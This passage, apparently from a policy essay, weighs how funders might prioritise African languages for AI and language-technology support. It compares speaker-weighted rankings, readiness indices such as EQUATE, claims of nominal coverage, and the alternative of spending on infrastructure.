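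General progress could even reduce targeted support. Occhini and colleagues report that investment in community projects has fallen because big companies' multilingual products seem adequate. They cite other work for this claim and give no amounts, so it's hard to tell how common such cuts are.

### The money would do more good elsewhere

Electricity and internet access come first for anyone who has neither. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. Misra and colleagues also partly support this objection. They attribute about a fifth of the difference in AI use to language, which leaves about four-fifths for income, infrastructure and other causes.

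Language work costs little by comparison. According to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026), the programme offered grants of up to $250,000, so its 26 projects received at most $6.5 million in total. That is about 1.3 US cents for each of the 500 million people who speak the languages they cover. If connecting a household to the grid cost $1,000, the same money would connect 6,500 households.

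Each person in those households would gain far more than a Hausa speaker gains from a somewhat better dataset. But developers can reuse an open dataset for millions of people at almost no extra cost, while every village needs its own power line. Which option does more good depends on how many people use the resulting tools and how much they benefit, and neither figure is available. The programme received more than 800 applications and funded about 3% of them, so it could probably have spent more money on worthwhile projects.

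Small grants can achieve more in grammatical analysis than in translation or speech. Blasi and colleagues found that low-cost collaborations among linguists had produced good tools for analysing grammar in many languages. Translation and speech need more money because they depend on large datasets and a lot of computing.

Spending on schooling also overlaps with supporting African languages. Occhini and colleagues cite a UNESCO estimate that 40% of the world's people lack access to education in a language they speak or understand. Textbooks and recordings in those languages would help pupils and give developers material to train models on. Injibara University in Ethiopia has a LINGUA Africa grant to build a collection of such materials for primary schools, in Awngi, a language of the country's north-west.

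### Coverage can be nominal

A company can list a language as supported even if its model barely works in it. Massoud and Ahmadi count a language as covered if the model's training data included any text in it. By that measure, Apertus, an open model from 2025, covers 1,849 languages, while the broadest of the nine benchmarks they checked tests 204. Outsiders have no standard way to check how well a model works in a language that no benchmark includes.

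Counts of supported African languages have the same weakness. African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026) describes a comparison of 20 large and small models. Together they supported 41 African languages, but only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy had consistent support. Those 41 are about 2% of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. Barker uses the other 98% in a heading, but that figure doesn't measure the share of people whose languages are unsupported.

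Occhini and colleagues call claims that inflate coverage in this way "representation washing". They ranked languages by number of models and found that a language ranked below about 196th is more likely than not to have no benchmark.

A serious objection to funding long lists of languages is that models may support many of them in name only. Funders can avoid much of this problem by paying for a test alongside each model and judging the project by the result. Masakhane's Hub plans benchmarks in up to 100 African languages, which would also help people check the claims of companies that the Hub doesn't fund.

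### How speaker weights change the ranking

The framework that Blasi and colleagues use for averages can also rank languages. A language's weight, d, depends on its number of speakers and the exponent τ, and its utility, u, runs from 0 to 1. If the technology became perfect in that language, the global score would rise by:

gain = d × (1 − u)

A language therefore ranks high if it has a large weight, poor technology or both. Here is how each of three invented languages would contribute to the total possible gain:

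| Language | Speakers | Utility | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 500 million | 0.9 | 62.5% | 34% | 6% |
| Medium | 50 million | 0.4 | 37.5% | 65% | 35% |
| Small | 5,000 | 0 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 59% |

When τ is 1, the large language comes first even though its technology is already good, because a small improvement reaches so many people. The small language comes first when τ is 0, and the medium one comes first for any τ between about 0.06 and 0.78. People who disagree about the right balance could therefore still agree to put the medium language first.

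Blasi and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their method to real languages. These are some of the languages that came out as priorities:

| Emphasis | Priority languages |
|---|---|
| Number of speakers | Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish |
| A balance of speakers and languages | Amharic, Bambara, Yoruba, Oromo, Bengali, Thai, Urdu, Kurdish |
| Every language equally | Aimele, Itelmen, North Sami, Warlpiri |

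None of the examples at either end is African. Speaker numbers alone don't put African languages first worldwide, because Mandarin and Hindi have many more speakers. The African languages in this ranking rise to the top when small languages get some extra weight but not equal weight. A funder that works only in Africa would probably start with languages such as Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin if it set τ at 1.

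The ranking dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. Since then, models have become much better in Amharic and Yoruba, at least in text, so the possible gain in those languages has shrunk. A similar formula with current scores would probably rank languages such as Wolof and Twi higher. The formula also doesn't account for how much harder it is to achieve perfect technology in Bambara than in Spanish, given that Bambara has only a tiny fraction as much text.

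### Four levels of readiness

Azime and colleagues start from what already exists. They set out to choose African languages for AI safety benchmarks, and sorted them into four categories in their October 2026 report:

| Category | Number of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu, Somali, Afrikaans, Egyptian Arabic, Nigerian Pidgin |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Oromo, Twi, Tswana, Bemba, Tsonga, Tunisian Arabic |
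| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Bambara, Lingala, Luganda, Ewe, Tigrinya, Kikuyu, Malagasy, Moroccan Arabic |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

One ranking of languages by priority is based on the amount of text in FineWeb-2 for each language, the quality of Gemini's translations into it, its number of speakers, and whether any country where people speak it has a national AI policy. The ranking has no stated formula for combining these factors. Languages missing from FLORES-200 go into the last category by default, whether they have millions of speakers or a few hundred.

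Some placements look odd next to test results. Twi is a category above Luganda, but GPT-4o scored roughly 10 to 20 points higher in Luganda than in Twi on all three IrokoBench tests. The policy criterion may partly explain this, since Azime and colleagues list Ghana, but not Uganda, among the 12 African countries with an AI policy. They also put Twi and Akan in different categories, although Twi is a form of Akan. Malagasy is only "emerging", yet it had consistent support in the comparison that African Business describes, and the best model scored 95% in Plateau Malagasy on *Global PIQA*'s translated questions.

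A national policy is weak evidence that a country will support a particular language. Azime and colleagues also surveyed speakers and technologists in several countries, and most respondents didn't know about their country's AI strategy or investments.

Azime and colleagues treat good translation as a key sign that a language is ready for testing. But poor translation can hide safety failures, so the languages with the least reliable safeguards may wait longest. There is a practical reason to wait, because if a model can't interpret a question in Fon, a safety test in Fon mostly measures poor comprehension. Still, refusing to answer a question about a medical emergency can also do harm, and a very simple test would detect that.

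### The EQUATE index

Occhini and colleagues' readiness index, EQUATE, covers far more languages, scoring 6,003 of them on 29 features in three groups: AI resources such as text and models, digital infrastructure such as phones and internet speed, and social and economic conditions such as schooling and income. The weights come from surveys of 28 experts in language technology and 20 in technology adoption. The features they ranked highest in each group were the amount of text in Common Crawl, the share of households with phones and the language's institutional status.

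EQUATE multiplies the three group scores and takes the cube root:

score = (resources × infrastructure × social and economic conditions)^(1/3)

It then lowers the result for certain missing yes-or-no features, such as a cybersecurity law. Because EQUATE multiplies the group scores, a high score in one group can't fully make up for a low score in another. A language with 0.9 for infrastructure, 0.9 for social conditions and 0.1 for resources would have a plain average of 0.63 but scores only 0.43 in EQUATE. The method makes sense for judging whether a project is feasible, but it penalises a language for the shortage of text that a project might fix.

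Funders can learn most from comparing how ready each language is for language technology with how much support it already has. Occhini and colleagues identify 597 languages, mainly in Africa and Asia, that seem ready but have fewer than three models or tools. Some have web text or a Bible translation to build on, and others have archives of recordings or detailed grammars. Choosing these languages would avoid those that many developers already work on and those with almost no material to start from.

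EQUATE's local detail is less reliable than its long list of features suggests. It links each language to regional statistics through a single central point, which suits a language spoken in a small area better than widespread ones like Hausa or Swahili. Where a region has no data, it uses the average of other regions in the country. Where a whole country has none, it uses figures from a country at a similar level of development.

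Occhini and colleagues state that readiness measures only whether development is feasible. A community may not want the technology, and they argue that asking its speakers is the only adequate way to find out. CHIA, the Cambridge research centre that one of them directs, goes further, saying that the index can help people decide where AI would have the greatest impact. The index can't show that on its own, because it doesn't measure how much people need a tool or whether they would use it.

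### Readiness and need point in different directions

A language with plenty of text, good scores and official backing looks ready, but for the same reasons its speakers already have better tools. Blasi and colleagues favoured four African languages when they used balanced weights. Of these, Amharic and Yoruba are "fully ready", but Bambara is only "emerging". A funder who starts with the "fully ready" group would leave Bambara until late, despite its high priority in the balanced ranking.

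The amount of existing research on a language should also carry some weight in deciding which to support first. Belay and colleagues counted 204 papers on Amharic and found that East African languages generally got more research than those of West and Southern Africa, even though Hausa and Igbo have many speakers. Another Amharic dataset may still be worthwhile, but it is less likely to fill a gap than a first dataset for the same task in another language.

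Developers left to themselves don't reliably choose languages by either readiness or need. In 2013, Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*. According to Occhini and colleagues, Somali and Igbo still had no machine translation at that time.

Recent African programmes have chosen a mixture of languages. For African Next Voices, researchers in Kenya recorded Dholuo, Maasai, Kalenjin, Somali and Kikuyu, from three language groups. Those in Nigeria chose widely spoken languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and worked with a partner to add Bambara (NTU Singapore, 2025). LINGUA Africa let applicants propose the languages. Swahili appears in five of its 26 projects, Dholuo in at least four, and Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, in only one. An open call finds teams that are ready to work, but it can miss large languages whose speakers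 have fewer institutions to apply on their behalf.

A better order would be based first on how many people have no good alternative, then on how much a project could improve the tools they can use and what it would cost. By that standard, new funding for Wolof looks more valuable than new funding for Afrikaans, although Afrikaans is in the highest readiness category. Afrikaans already has far more web text, and many of its speakers also know English, while many Wolof speakers never learned to read French.

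The kind of support should also depend on the language. For Hausa and Swahili, speech recordings and safety tests would probably help more than another collection of web text. Wolof, Bambara and Twi need text as well as speech. For a language with a few thousand speakers, a dictionary and a well-kept archive of recordings may be more useful than a chatbot, and both would still be available if its speakers later wanted a chatbot.
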